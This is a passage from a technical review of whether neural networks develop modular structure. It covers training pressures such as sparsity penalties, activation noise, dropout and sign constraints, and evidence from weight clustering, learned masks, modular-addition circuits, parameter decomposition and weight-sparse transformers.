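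In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) built such a penalty into gradient-based training. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position in space and adds λΣd|w| to the loss, where d is the length of each connection and w is its weight. It also adds a similar penalty on each unit's bias term. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections still in place, so about every 200 steps the method also swaps pairs of units within a layer if that shortens the wiring. The units keep all their weights when they move, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes.

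In one test, a network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two parallel modules, each connected to the two inputs it needed. On a similar task, an L1 penalty without distances or swaps made the network fairly sparse but produced no visible modules.

The method makes the fit somewhat worse. The loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074 on the two formulas above, and by factors of about 8 and 11 on two other sets of formulas, but it stayed small. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent.

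The network trained on addition modulo 59 had three visibly separate branches and answered every question correctly. When Liu and colleagues removed one branch, accuracy fell to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the branch. They compare the branches to voters in a majority vote, but a majority should usually survive the loss of one voter, so it seems more likely that each branch supplied part of the answer. Either way, the separately wired branches all worked on the same task.

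### Sparsity in multitask networks

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested more directly whether parts of a network do separate jobs. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two seven-bit binary numbers. They estimated how much each weight mattered for each of the five functions, for instance by setting the weight to zero. Their modularity score is higher when important weights matter mainly for one function.

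| Strength of L1 penalty | Median score in the deepest hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.883 |
| 10 | 0.874 |

Without a penalty, the first layer scored about the same as the deepest (0.278), but with a penalty it specialised much less. This makes sense because all five functions start from the same two numbers, so they can share early steps.

Shi and colleagues also kept only the weights that mattered most for one function and set the others to zero. With a strong L1 penalty, a small set of weights was enough to preserve the function, while accuracy on other functions fell. A penalty on squared weights gave larger sets, lower accuracy and less specialisation in the deeper layers. They found similar function-specific sets in a very small transformer.

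They then tested reuse, which few experiments on modularity do. They used the weights for addition to compute a + b, rounded the outputs to clean bits, and passed them with a to the weights for multiplication. Without retraining, the combination computed a(a + b) at least as well as the full network at sparsity penalty strengths of 5 and 10. With no penalty, it still worked to some extent but needed much larger sets of weights.

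The task's design also helped. The researchers chose the five functions in advance and gave each its own outputs, and the deepest weights are close to those outputs. Language models have to learn skills that nobody has listed, and most of those skills share the same output words.

### Noise in the activations

In the brain, the variability of a neuron's firing tends to grow with its average firing rate. If the firing follows a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the average. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) added noise of this kind to artificial networks that had to apply a different nonlinear function to each of four independent inputs. Every unit with activation h received noise with variance σ²|h|^α, where σ was 0.1 and α determined how the noise grew with activity.

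With α = 0, the noise was the same for every unit, and the trained networks were densely connected. With α = 1 (Poisson-like noise) and α = 2, the connections formed four separate groups, one for each input. Stronger noise made the groups more distinct but increased the error.

The effect follows from a short calculation. If a hidden unit i connects to an output k with weight W_ki, its noise reaches that output multiplied by W_ki. The noise in different units is independent, so the variances add up. In a network with one hidden layer, the average increase in the squared error is

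σ² Σᵢ |hᵢ|^α Σₖ W_ki²

Each unit's penalty is its activity to the power α, times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. When α = 0, this is a penalty on squared weights, so constant noise acts like weight decay.

The separate and rotated networks for x₁² + x₂² show the difference. For the input x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the expression gives these values, in units of σ²:

| Noise | Separate halves | Rotated layer |
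|---|---|---|
| Constant (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson-like (α = 1) | 5 | 6.4 |
| Proportional to activity (α = 2) | 17 | 20.3 |

The rotated network's first unit adds two positive signals, so it is very active, and its outgoing weight is also large. If the signals were independent and averaged zero, they would cancel as often as they reinforced each other, and for α = 2 the two arrangements would have the same average penalty. Qian and colleagues found that this kind of noise left a linear network densely connected, which fits the calculation.

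They then removed the noise and added a version of the formula to the loss as an ordinary penalty. The networks became modular again. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules, but left some units permanently inactive. Networks with tanh or sigmoid activation functions, which level off for large inputs, were less modular.

In another test, the network had to mix two of the four signals. It mixed them in the first layer when the task required mixing before the nonlinear functions, and kept them apart until the last layer when the task required mixing afterwards. The penalty therefore allows mixing that a task needs but confines it to as few layers as possible.

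Learning the modules requires a lot of data. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a flexible network needs examples that are close together but differ in that input. Suppose "close" means within one part in m of the range of each input. With D inputs, a neighbourhood of that size contains about 1 in m^D of the examples, and the network needs at least D of them there. The total number of examples needed is therefore roughly proportional to D·m^D. With m = 5, D·m^D is 2,500 for four inputs, about 3 million for eight and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 20. In the experiments, the amount of data needed also grew exponentially with D.

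This growth depends on the learner as well as the task. Qian and colleagues point out that a learner that already knew which input belonged to which output would need no more examples than for one input. Even without that knowledge, a learner could check how well each input alone predicts each output, and would soon find a perfect match for every output. The number of examples needed grows exponentially only for a learner that has to consider every possible interaction between the inputs.

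### Dropout and weight decay

If noise and penalties can produce modules, two common training methods, weight decay and dropout, might already do so. Weight decay should remove connections that contribute little. Dropout sets each unit's activation to zero with some probability at every training step. If that probability is 0.1, a computation that needs ten particular units has all of them available in only 35 per cent of steps, while one that needs three has them in 73 per cent. Dropout should therefore favour computations that depend on few units.

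The objection is that a network can also protect itself against dropout with more connections. Dropout sometimes removes a signal completely when only one unit carries it, but if ten units carry copies and the next layer averages them, the variance of the noise is a tenth as large.

The example with x₁ and the correlated signal x₂ shows that dropout can preserve connections between modules. Both signals are always +1 or −1, so dropout with probability p has the same average effect as weight decay of strength p/(1 − p). For p = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8, the final cross-connection is about 0.15, but it would disappear without dropout or weight decay. Dropout makes the two modules depend on each other more because each carries a partial backup of the other's signal.

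Qian and colleagues found that dropout with a probability of 0.05 produced modular connections. The variance of dropout noise grows with the square of a unit's activation, so dropout belongs to the case α = 2. Their four inputs were independent, so no group of units could back up another, and connections between groups would only have added noise. Extra connections within a group could still help. Dropout can therefore make a network more modular when its tasks use unrelated signals and less modular when they use overlapping ones.

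The argument that weight decay favours modularity is weaker, because weight decay gives the separate and rotated arrangements the same penalty and doesn't hold absent connections at zero. Qian and colleagues found no modular wiring with this penalty, and in the experiments by Shi and colleagues it had much less effect than an L1 penalty. A later section covers clustering measurements in networks trained with dropout.

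### Fixed signs

Another way to encourage modules is to restrict the weights. According to Dale's principle in neuroscience, a neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to recurrent networks by giving all the recurrent weights leaving a unit the same sign, which training can change. On 20 cognitive tasks, these networks performed as well as ordinary recurrent networks. Their connections were sparser and had higher modularity scores under two clustering methods.

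In a simpler task, the networks had to choose the stronger of two noisy signals. The units formed two groups, one for each choice, with mostly excitatory connections within each group and inhibitory connections between them. Ordinary networks showed no such pattern. The groups are specialised but not independent, because each influences the other's choice through inhibition. The modularity score accounts for the sign of each connection, so it may treat strong inhibition between groups as separation.

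The sign rule may not be the only cause of the sparsity. In the design used by Wang and colleagues, each weight's size is an adjustable number, with negative values replaced by zero. About half of these numbers start out negative, so about half of the possible recurrent connections start at exactly zero and receive no gradient. Gradient descent cannot create these connections, however useful they would be. This removes much of the pressure towards mixing described in the previous section, whatever the signs of the other weights.

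The networks also forgot less when they learned four tasks in rotation. Two of the tasks required choosing the stronger signal, and the other two required choosing the weaker one. Gradients for tasks with the same rule were similar, while gradients for tasks with opposite rules were nearly perpendicular. This is close to the arrangement Riemer and colleagues recommend, in which tasks share weights where they agree and use separate ones where they conflict. In ordinary networks, the gradients were about equally similar whether the tasks had the same rule or opposite rules.

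### The range of the data

Qian and colleagues used independent inputs, but independence isn't strictly necessary for modularity. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies linear networks that encode several variables and then reconstruct them exactly. The networks' activations can't be negative, and each network minimises the sum of its squared activations and squared weights. A representation is modular here if each unit depends on only one variable.

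Activations can't be negative, so each unit needs a constant offset large enough to cancel its lowest input. Suppose two variables s₁ and s₂ range from −1 to 1. Separate units can carry s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. Mixed units can carry (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, each plus the offset it needs. The weight penalty is the same in both cases, so the comparison depends only on activity.

| Pairs that occur in the data | Correlation | Mean squared activity, separate units | Mean squared activity, mixed units |
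|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations of −1 and +1, equally often | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, with matching signs 90 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| Only (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the first two rows, both variables can be at their lowest together, so a mixed unit needs a large offset. In the last row, one variable is always zero when the other is at an extreme, so a smaller offset is enough and mixing saves energy even though the variables are uncorrelated.

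Dorrell and colleagues proved a condition for modularity that applies to any set of data points. The best representation is modular exactly when the smallest convex shape containing all the points encloses a particular ellipse. This ellipse depends on the correlations and on each variable's lowest value. For uncorrelated variables with a lowest value of −1, it is a circle of radius 1. The square in the first row of the table encloses this circle, but the diamond in the last row does not.

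Removing a single point can therefore change the best representation from modular to mixed. The representation is this sensitive partly because the network must reconstruct every point exactly. When the researchers allowed some error, the network ignored very improbable points. So a rare combination of variables may favour modules only if it occurs often enough for errors on it to matter.

The theorem concerns the best linear representation, but experiments with nonlinear networks showed the same tendency. In one, a network received an image with one lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing combinations of extreme values made the network mix the two variables much more than adding correlations while keeping every combination did. Removing a diagonal band of combinations, which left the overall range intact, did not cause mixing. Without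 the restrictions on activity and weights, the network did not separate the variables even when they were independent.

Another experiment used a network that moved through rooms while tracking its own position and its displacement from a reward. The reward was in a random place in some rooms and in one of two fixed places in others. The network used separate units for position and displacement as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards. When every room used the fixed places, individual units responded to both quantities.

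The earlier case of redundant inputs fits this pattern, because half of the four combinations never occur when x₂ always equals x₁.

### Pressures in language-model training

Weight decay is common in language-model training, but there is less evidence that it produces modules than there is for any of the other pressures. The standard loss doesn't penalise the absolute values of weights, activity or connection length, and ordinary transformers don't restrict the signs of a unit's outgoing weights. Developers could add such pressures. Liu and colleagues applied their method to a two-layer transformer but left open whether it would work for large language models. A later section covers transformers whose training keeps most of their weights at zero.

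Random mini-batches create noise in the gradients, not in the activations. Dropout does create noise in the activations, but a model can be trained without it. The noise in the activations is then mostly rounding error, which grows roughly in proportion to the number being stored, as in the case α = 2. Rounding in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes a number by at most about 0.4 per cent, whereas the noise that Qian and colleagues added had a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The penalty depends on the square of the noise's size, so any pressure from rounding would be at least 600 times weaker.

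Language models are trained on the same subproblems in many combinations, such as the same arithmetic in different languages and in both stories and textbooks. In the 2009 model, such variety was enough to rule out blended solutions. However, the text shows which task applies, so a language model doesn't have to change to suit a new goal, as the logic circuits did. Later training stages change the objective, but only a few times.

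The range of combinations in the data also varies. Almost any topic can appear in almost any language, which favours separating the two. Python's syntax rarely appears with another programming language's library functions, so a network gains less by separating them. But the theory also requires non-negative activations and a penalty on activity. The standard loss has no such penalty, and each transformer layer adds its output to a running total that can be negative.

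## Do ordinarily trained networks contain modules?

Ordinary training includes few of these pressures. Researchers have studied the networks it produces by clustering their weights, deleting parts to see what breaks, and working out the algorithms that some of them use. Much of this work has used small image classifiers and toy tasks, but some examines language models.

### Clusters in the weights

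One way to look for modules is to treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each weight is a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. The aim is to divide the nodes into k groups with strong links inside and weak links between. For a group S, let cut(S) be the total strength of the links that leave it, and let vol(S) be the total strength of all links at its nodes, counting links inside the group twice because both ends are in it. The normalised cut adds up one fraction per group:

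Σ cut(S)/vol(S)

A lower score means a more modular network. If two groups each have internal links of total strength 4, and links of total strength 2 join them, each group contributes 2/10 and the score is 0.4. Dividing the neurons into k groups without regard to the links would give a score of about k − 1, which is 1 here. Splitting off a single weakly connected neuron doesn't produce a low score, because all of its links leave the group and its fraction is 1.

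A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. It gives each neuron a few numbers, calculated from the eigenvectors of a matrix of links, so that strongly linked neurons get similar numbers. It then groups neurons whose numbers are close.

In 2020, researchers at Berkeley applied this method to small, fully connected image classifiers. They trained the networks and then pruned them by setting the smallest weights to zero. The pruned networks were often significantly more modular than random networks with the same sparsity and distribution of weights. Networks trained with dropout were much more modular still.

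Dropout could have had the opposite effect, because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping signals, and in the earlier example with two correlated signals, dropout preserved the connection between modules. The clustering suggests that dropout's pressure towards computations with few units was stronger here. But units that can substitute for one another could also form a cluster, so the score doesn't show that the clusters did different jobs.

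A year later, the group replaced this paper with a new one that called networks "clusterable" instead of "modular". It reported that trained networks are typically more clusterable than randomly initialised ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

The random networks were as sparse as the trained ones, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the clusters, but either training or pruning could have produced them. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured modularity in a way that doesn't depend on pruning. Their score, C, is the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, C was about 0.6 for two clusters, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They call such clusters "highly enmeshed",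 and found similar results in Pythia-70m, a small language model.

Even 0.6 may overstate the effect of training, because the clustering algorithm searches for a good division. Suppose a layer has 64 inputs and normally distributed random weights. If we divide the inputs into two halves at random, and group each output unit with the half whose weights into it have the larger sum of squares, C is already about 0.57. The 2020 study's comparison with random networks was therefore important.

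Pruning can then turn a slight tendency into a strong one. Suppose C is 0.6 because the weights inside clusters are typically 1.22 times as large as the weights between them. If both kinds are normally distributed, C rises to about 0.70 when pruning keeps the largest tenth of all weights, and to about 0.84 when it keeps only the largest hundredth. On this account, training makes the weights inside clusters slightly larger, and pruning then raises C by removing a larger share of the weights between clusters. An unpruned network keeps its many weak connections, which together can matter as much as a few strong ones.

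Scores based on the size of weights can also be misleading. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's bias and all its incoming weights by 10, and dividing all its outgoing weights by 10, changes which links look strong but doesn't change the network's output.

### Do the clusters do separate jobs?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, members of the same group tested what the clusters do (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021). They deleted each cluster within a layer and measured how far accuracy fell, then compared this with the effect of deleting each of 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. The table gives their results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. Values in the middle column are higher when more clusters are unusually important than expected by chance.

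| Network and images | Evidence of unusually important clusters (chance = 0.98) | Importance of the average cluster (random group = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet photographs | 1.42 | 0.93 |

All five networks had some clusters that were unusually important, but in three of them the average cluster mattered less than a random group. Clustering therefore finds some important parts but does not divide the whole network into such parts.

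Hod and colleagues also generated an image for each group that excited its neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can excite a whole cluster, the cluster's neurons probably respond to related features. By this measure, clusters were reliably more coherent than random groups. But deleting a cluster rarely harmed performance on some classes much more than on others, and it often affected classes more evenly than deleting a random group did. The clusters therefore seem to reflect features of the input, such as textures or shapes, rather than the classes the network predicts. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) described image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". That is a generous summary if the average cluster is no more important than a random one.

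Golechha and colleagues instead enforced separate clusters and tested whether they specialised. They divided the units in a layer into four arbitrary clusters and added a term to the training loss that rewarded a high C. A small transformer still learned modular addition perfectly when all of its components split completely into clusters. At least on this task, gradient descent can therefore find an equally accurate solution with separate wiring if the loss rewards it.

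The clusters were no more specialised than arbitrary groups in ordinary networks. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but the ordinary network also had groups that specialised in certain classes. When the researchers fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary version had clusters that specialised in a category of question, and the clustered version performed worse. For about 80 per cent of the examples, no cluster in the clustered version of GPT-2, an older language model, could predict the right answer by itself.

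But the clustered CIFAR-10 network had smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that didn't help the network recognise a given class, then counted the remaining parameters. The ordinary network's circuits had 61 per cent more parameters on average. The reward discouraged only 1,024 connections in a network with 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections can't explain the difference, and training must have reorganised the circuits.

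Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail. Four clusters are too few to correspond to a language model's many skills. They also applied the measure to one weight matrix at a time, so neighbouring layers can still mix information between clusters.

### Learned masks

Researchers who use clustering identify parts from the wiring and then test what each part does. Csordás and colleagues started with a job and looked for the weights that do it. They trained a network, froze its weights and gave every weight an on/off switch. They then trained only the switches on one job, such as addition without multiplication, with a penalty for keeping weights on. Each switch is random during this training, and gradient descent adjusts its probability of being on. The weights that are on at the end form a mask for the job. Inverting the mask deletes exactly those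 weights and shows whether other jobs need them.

One test of specialisation used networks that add or multiply modulo 100. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specifies which one to perform. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When only the weights for addition remained, an ordinary feedforward network tended to add even when instructed to multiply, as we would expect if it had a separate adder. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

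The test for reuse required networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. Both the feedforward network and the LSTM learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. Deleting the weights for a + b reduced accuracy on that sum from 100 per cent to 20 per cent in the feedforward network and 2 per cent in the LSTM, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 94 and 100 per cent respectively.

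A feedforward network can't use one adder for two sums at once, so the researchers presented the sums separately when they tested it. The LSTM works in steps, so it could have used one adder for both sums in turn, but it didn't, even when the input pairs arrived one after the other. In both tests, weight sharing between two jobs depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same job.

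Csordás and colleagues think networks rarely reuse parts because it is difficult to route information to them. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring each pair of numbers to it in the same format and send the results to different places. Ordinary weights both move information and transform it, so sending information by a new route tends to change its format. Reuse also doesn't lower the training loss in this task, because two adders fit the data as well as one.

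The same problem appeared in networks that learned a series of tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits after a different scrambling of the pixels. A network could have unscrambled the image in its first layer and reused the later layers, but training mostly used new weights for each task until few remained. The later layers did share weights when the researchers made the switches for weights used in earlier tasks much more likely to start on than the others.

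Csordás and colleagues also examined language tasks that require a network to combine known words, such as translating "jump twice" into two jumps. After the networks had learned all the combinations, the researchers trained a mask on a restricted set of examples in which "jump", unlike other actions, appeared only by itself. The mask removed almost half of the weights leading to the "jump" output, and the remaining network often failed on combinations with "jump". If a network applied one rule for "twice" to every action, it would not need extra weights for jumping twice.

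Finding a subnetwork that performs a task by using a mask doesn't prove that training built a module for that task. Golechha and colleagues mention an experiment in which masks alone found subnetworks that performed well on various tasks inside a network with fixed *random* weights. The evidence from the two additions is stronger, because deleting one set of weights impaired one sum and spared the other, and deleting the other set did the reverse. The evidence from "jump" is weaker, because a penalty on weights can also remove weights that merely make a correct rule more reliable.

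### Clocks and pizzas

Masks show which weights a job needs but not how those weights do the job. On small tasks, researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for small transformers that learned to add modulo 59.

These networks usually place the numbers from 0 to 58 on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Its score for each possible answer c is

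cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct answer. Adding angles this way requires multiplying sines and cosines. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in its input.

Zhong and colleagues found that networks without adjustable attention used another algorithm, which they named Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. The score becomes

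|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and carries almost no information about the sum.

The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. One network mainly used 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the circle with k = 17, but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

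Each circle can work without the others, so the network has separable parts. But the parts all run the same algorithm at different frequencies, and none is reliable alone. The double addition also used several copies of one procedure, but here the copies are useful because they fail on different inputs.

The network also contained three weaker circles that together reached only 16.7 per cent accuracy and hardly affected its answers. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these formed early to cover the blind spots of the main circles, and that weight decay later made them unimportant. If so, some of the structure in a trained network is left over from earlier in training, and the final network doesn't need it.

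Gradient descent found both algorithms, and sometimes more complicated ones, on the same data. Which one it found depended on the architecture, and changed sharply as the researchers varied the network's width and the strength of attention. They suggest that a network is more likely to use Pizza if its architecture doesn't make multiplication easy.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are both versions of a more general algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Because 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but clusters of neurons can approximate such a split. Neurons in a cluster with k = 15 respond strongly to about every fourth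 number, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Clusters with other spacings narrow down the answer further, and the output adds their contributions. At this level of description, Clock and Pizza networks have the same modules.

### Splitting the weights of a language model

Clusters and masks can divide a network only along its existing units and weights, so finding modules that mix many units requires a more flexible method. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) wrote each weight matrix as a sum of parts, each of which responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces an output along one direction. The parts can outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix, so the method can also handle superposition.

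The rotated network for a + b, where a = x₁² and b = x₂², shows the advantage. Its hidden units carry 0.6a + 0.8b and −0.8a + 0.6b, so each unit mixes a and b. But the weight matrix is the sum of two parts that each use only one of these variables. One part maps a to (0.6a, −0.8a), and the other maps b to (0.8b, 0.6b).

A matrix can be written as a sum of such parts in infinitely many ways. The method searches for a sum in which each input needs as few parts as possible. A separate network learns to predict which parts each word or word fragment needs, and removing the others should not change the output. In the rotated network, an input with b = 0 needs only the first part. If a and b were never zero, nothing in the method would favour this division.

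The unnecessary parts also have to be removable in any combination. Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3, so neither counts as unnecessary. Two methods from 2025 led to the 2026 method. The later of the two tested random combinations, while the 2026 method searches for the combination that does the most damage, which makes it harder for a misleading division to pass.

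Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the parts were easy to interpret, judging by the text that activated them. Some attention computations were spread over several attention heads, the units into which designers divide an attention layer, so the model's learned divisions didn't match those of its architecture. The researchers could also manually rewrite the part of the model's algorithm that predicts emoticons.

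These results make it plausible that an ordinary language model has parts that people can find and edit. They are weaker evidence that training favours modules, because Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. That assumption could still have failed. If every computation needed nearly all the weights, no small set of parts would have reproduced the output after the most damaging removals.

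Using few parts per input is also a weaker property than modularity. Two parts that are never active at the same time can still depend on the same weights in later layers, so an update for one could disrupt the other.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to remove most of the connections during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each optimiser step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until about 1 in 1,000 weights remained in the sparsest models.

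They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other unit's activity was fixed at its average. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

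The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit is readable, but it isn't isolated from the rest of the network. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only 9 of which belong to the circuit, and some of the units also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

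The comparison with dense models is the most direct evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce compact circuits by default. The dense models had much larger circuits than sparse models with the same training loss. However, Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting the connections between individual units, so a compact circuit in a dense model would have looked large if it ran along directions that combine several units. They describe one hypothesis about superposition in which a dense model approximates a much larger sparse network with untangled parts.

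One of their tests gives this some support. A sparse model had to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Each bracket contributes 1/n to an average over n tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The researchers predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar algorithm in a less readable form, although different algorithms can fail on the same input.

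Sparse models are less capable than dense models of the same size. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, because they are too inefficient to train and run.

### Learning as program synthesis

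Some researchers see these algorithms as examples of a general rule. They hypothesize that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, the search for simple programs that explain the data. In theory, an ideal learner would consider every possible program and give more weight to shorter ones. No computer can do this, but gradient descent might find similar solutions by a different method.

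One argument comes from grokking, the delayed generalisation described earlier. When networks learn modular addition, the circular arrangement of numbers appears in their weights at about the time the networks start to get new sums right. The training loss was already low by then, so something other than a better fit to the training data favoured the general algorithm. Weight decay is one candidate, since the circular arrangement may need smaller weights than memorising the answers.

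Another argument comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers found that its car detector combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which in turn combine detectors for simpler shapes. Many later detectors use the same edge detectors, so the network does reuse its parts.

Two differences could explain why this seems to conflict with the results for double addition. Detectors for wheels and faces receive the same pixels, and Csordás and colleagues found that networks share weights when tasks share inputs. InceptionV1 is also a convolutional network, so its architecture guarantees that an edge detector works the same way everywhere in the image. Double addition is a harder test because the network has to learn to send different inputs to the same adder.

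That test also counts against a strong form of the hypothesis. The shortest program for two additions has one adding procedure and uses it twice. The LSTM could have worked this way, but it learned two procedures. Similarly, the trained picture networks described earlier drew the two wings of a butterfly separately instead of reusing one procedure. So gradient descent may favour algorithms over memorised answers without favouring the shortest or most modular algorithms.

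An advocate of the hypothesis similarly concedes that the evidence shows that networks can learn solutions built from parts, and that such solutions sometimes appear together with generalisation, but not that this always happens or that training has a consistent bias towards simplicity.

### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different properties, as the three networks for x₁² + x₂² already show. The table gives Golechha and colleagues' score C for the layer that separates or mixes the two signals, using the best division into two clusters. The other columns show whether deleting units or weights can remove x₁² while keeping x₂² exactly correct.

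| Arrangement | C | Can deleting hidden units isolate x₂²? | Can a weight mask isolate x₂²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate halves | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Rotated linear layer | 0.64 | No | Yes |
| Inputs mixed before squaring | 0.5 | No | Yes |

A mask works in all three networks because it can delete the weights that carry x₁ or x₁² into the layer. In the last network, the masks for x₁² and x₂² would each have to keep both hidden units and both of their outgoing weights. A researcher who only checked whether a mask exists would therefore call this network modular, while one who used clustering would call it tangled.

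Superposition makes clustering especially unreliable because a clustering algorithm puts each neuron in exactly one group. If every neuron takes part in five circuits, any grouping will split many of them, and the network will look non-modular. The circuits may still work separately, as in the hand-built networks described earlier, so a low clustering score is weak evidence that a network lacks functional modules.

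Studies of circuits tend to be biased in the other direction because researchers choose tasks they can hope to explain. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. Zhong and colleagues also found networks whose solutions were more complicated than Clock or Pizza. We can conclude from these studies that gradient descent sometimes produces readable circuits, but not what share of a network's computation those circuits account for.

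Methods that search for sparse parts may also impose some of the structure they find. Gao and colleagues forced weights to zero, and Csordás and colleagues penalised every weight a mask kept. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the parts so that each input would need only a few. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that first translate a network's activity into sparse features, because the resulting circuits may partly reflect the translation.

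Comparisons with other networks help show whether a method discovers structure or imposes it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights have explanations that people can check. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers had such explanations, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m, so the method doesn't find explanations for weights in just any network. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a weight with a clear explanation on one kind of text may have other functions on other kinds.

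## Do updates to densely connected networks disrupt what was already learned?

Ordinary training seems to leave most networks only partly modular, so an update for one input can change weights the network also uses for other inputs. According to the interference argument, such updates damage what a densely connected network has already learned, and this damage moves training towards modules. Most experiments test only the first claim. Evidence for the second would have to show a network's structure changing in response to interference.

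### Evolved networks that had to remember

The most direct comparison is in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), which evolved small networks as the brains of simulated animals. Each animal had to learn which foods were safe. Summer and winter each had their own four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the poisonous ones differed from one lifetime to the next. The seasons changed every five days for three years, so an animal that remembered the summer foods through the winter didn't have to test them again. Half of the 200 runs selected for performance alone. The other half also selected for having few connections, which encourages modularity.

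A perfect eater scores 1, and an animal that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5. The table gives median scores after 20,000 generations for the experiment and two variations on it.

| Condition | With connection cost | Without connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal seasons | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Learned weights reset to random values every season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No neurons that regulate learning | 0.72 | 0.70 |

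Resetting the weights prevented the networks from remembering anything and eliminated the advantage of the connection cost. The cost therefore seems to have helped networks retain old skills, not just learn new ones. In networks without the cost, the reset raised the score from 0.78 to 0.91, so what they had learned in one season hindered them in the next.

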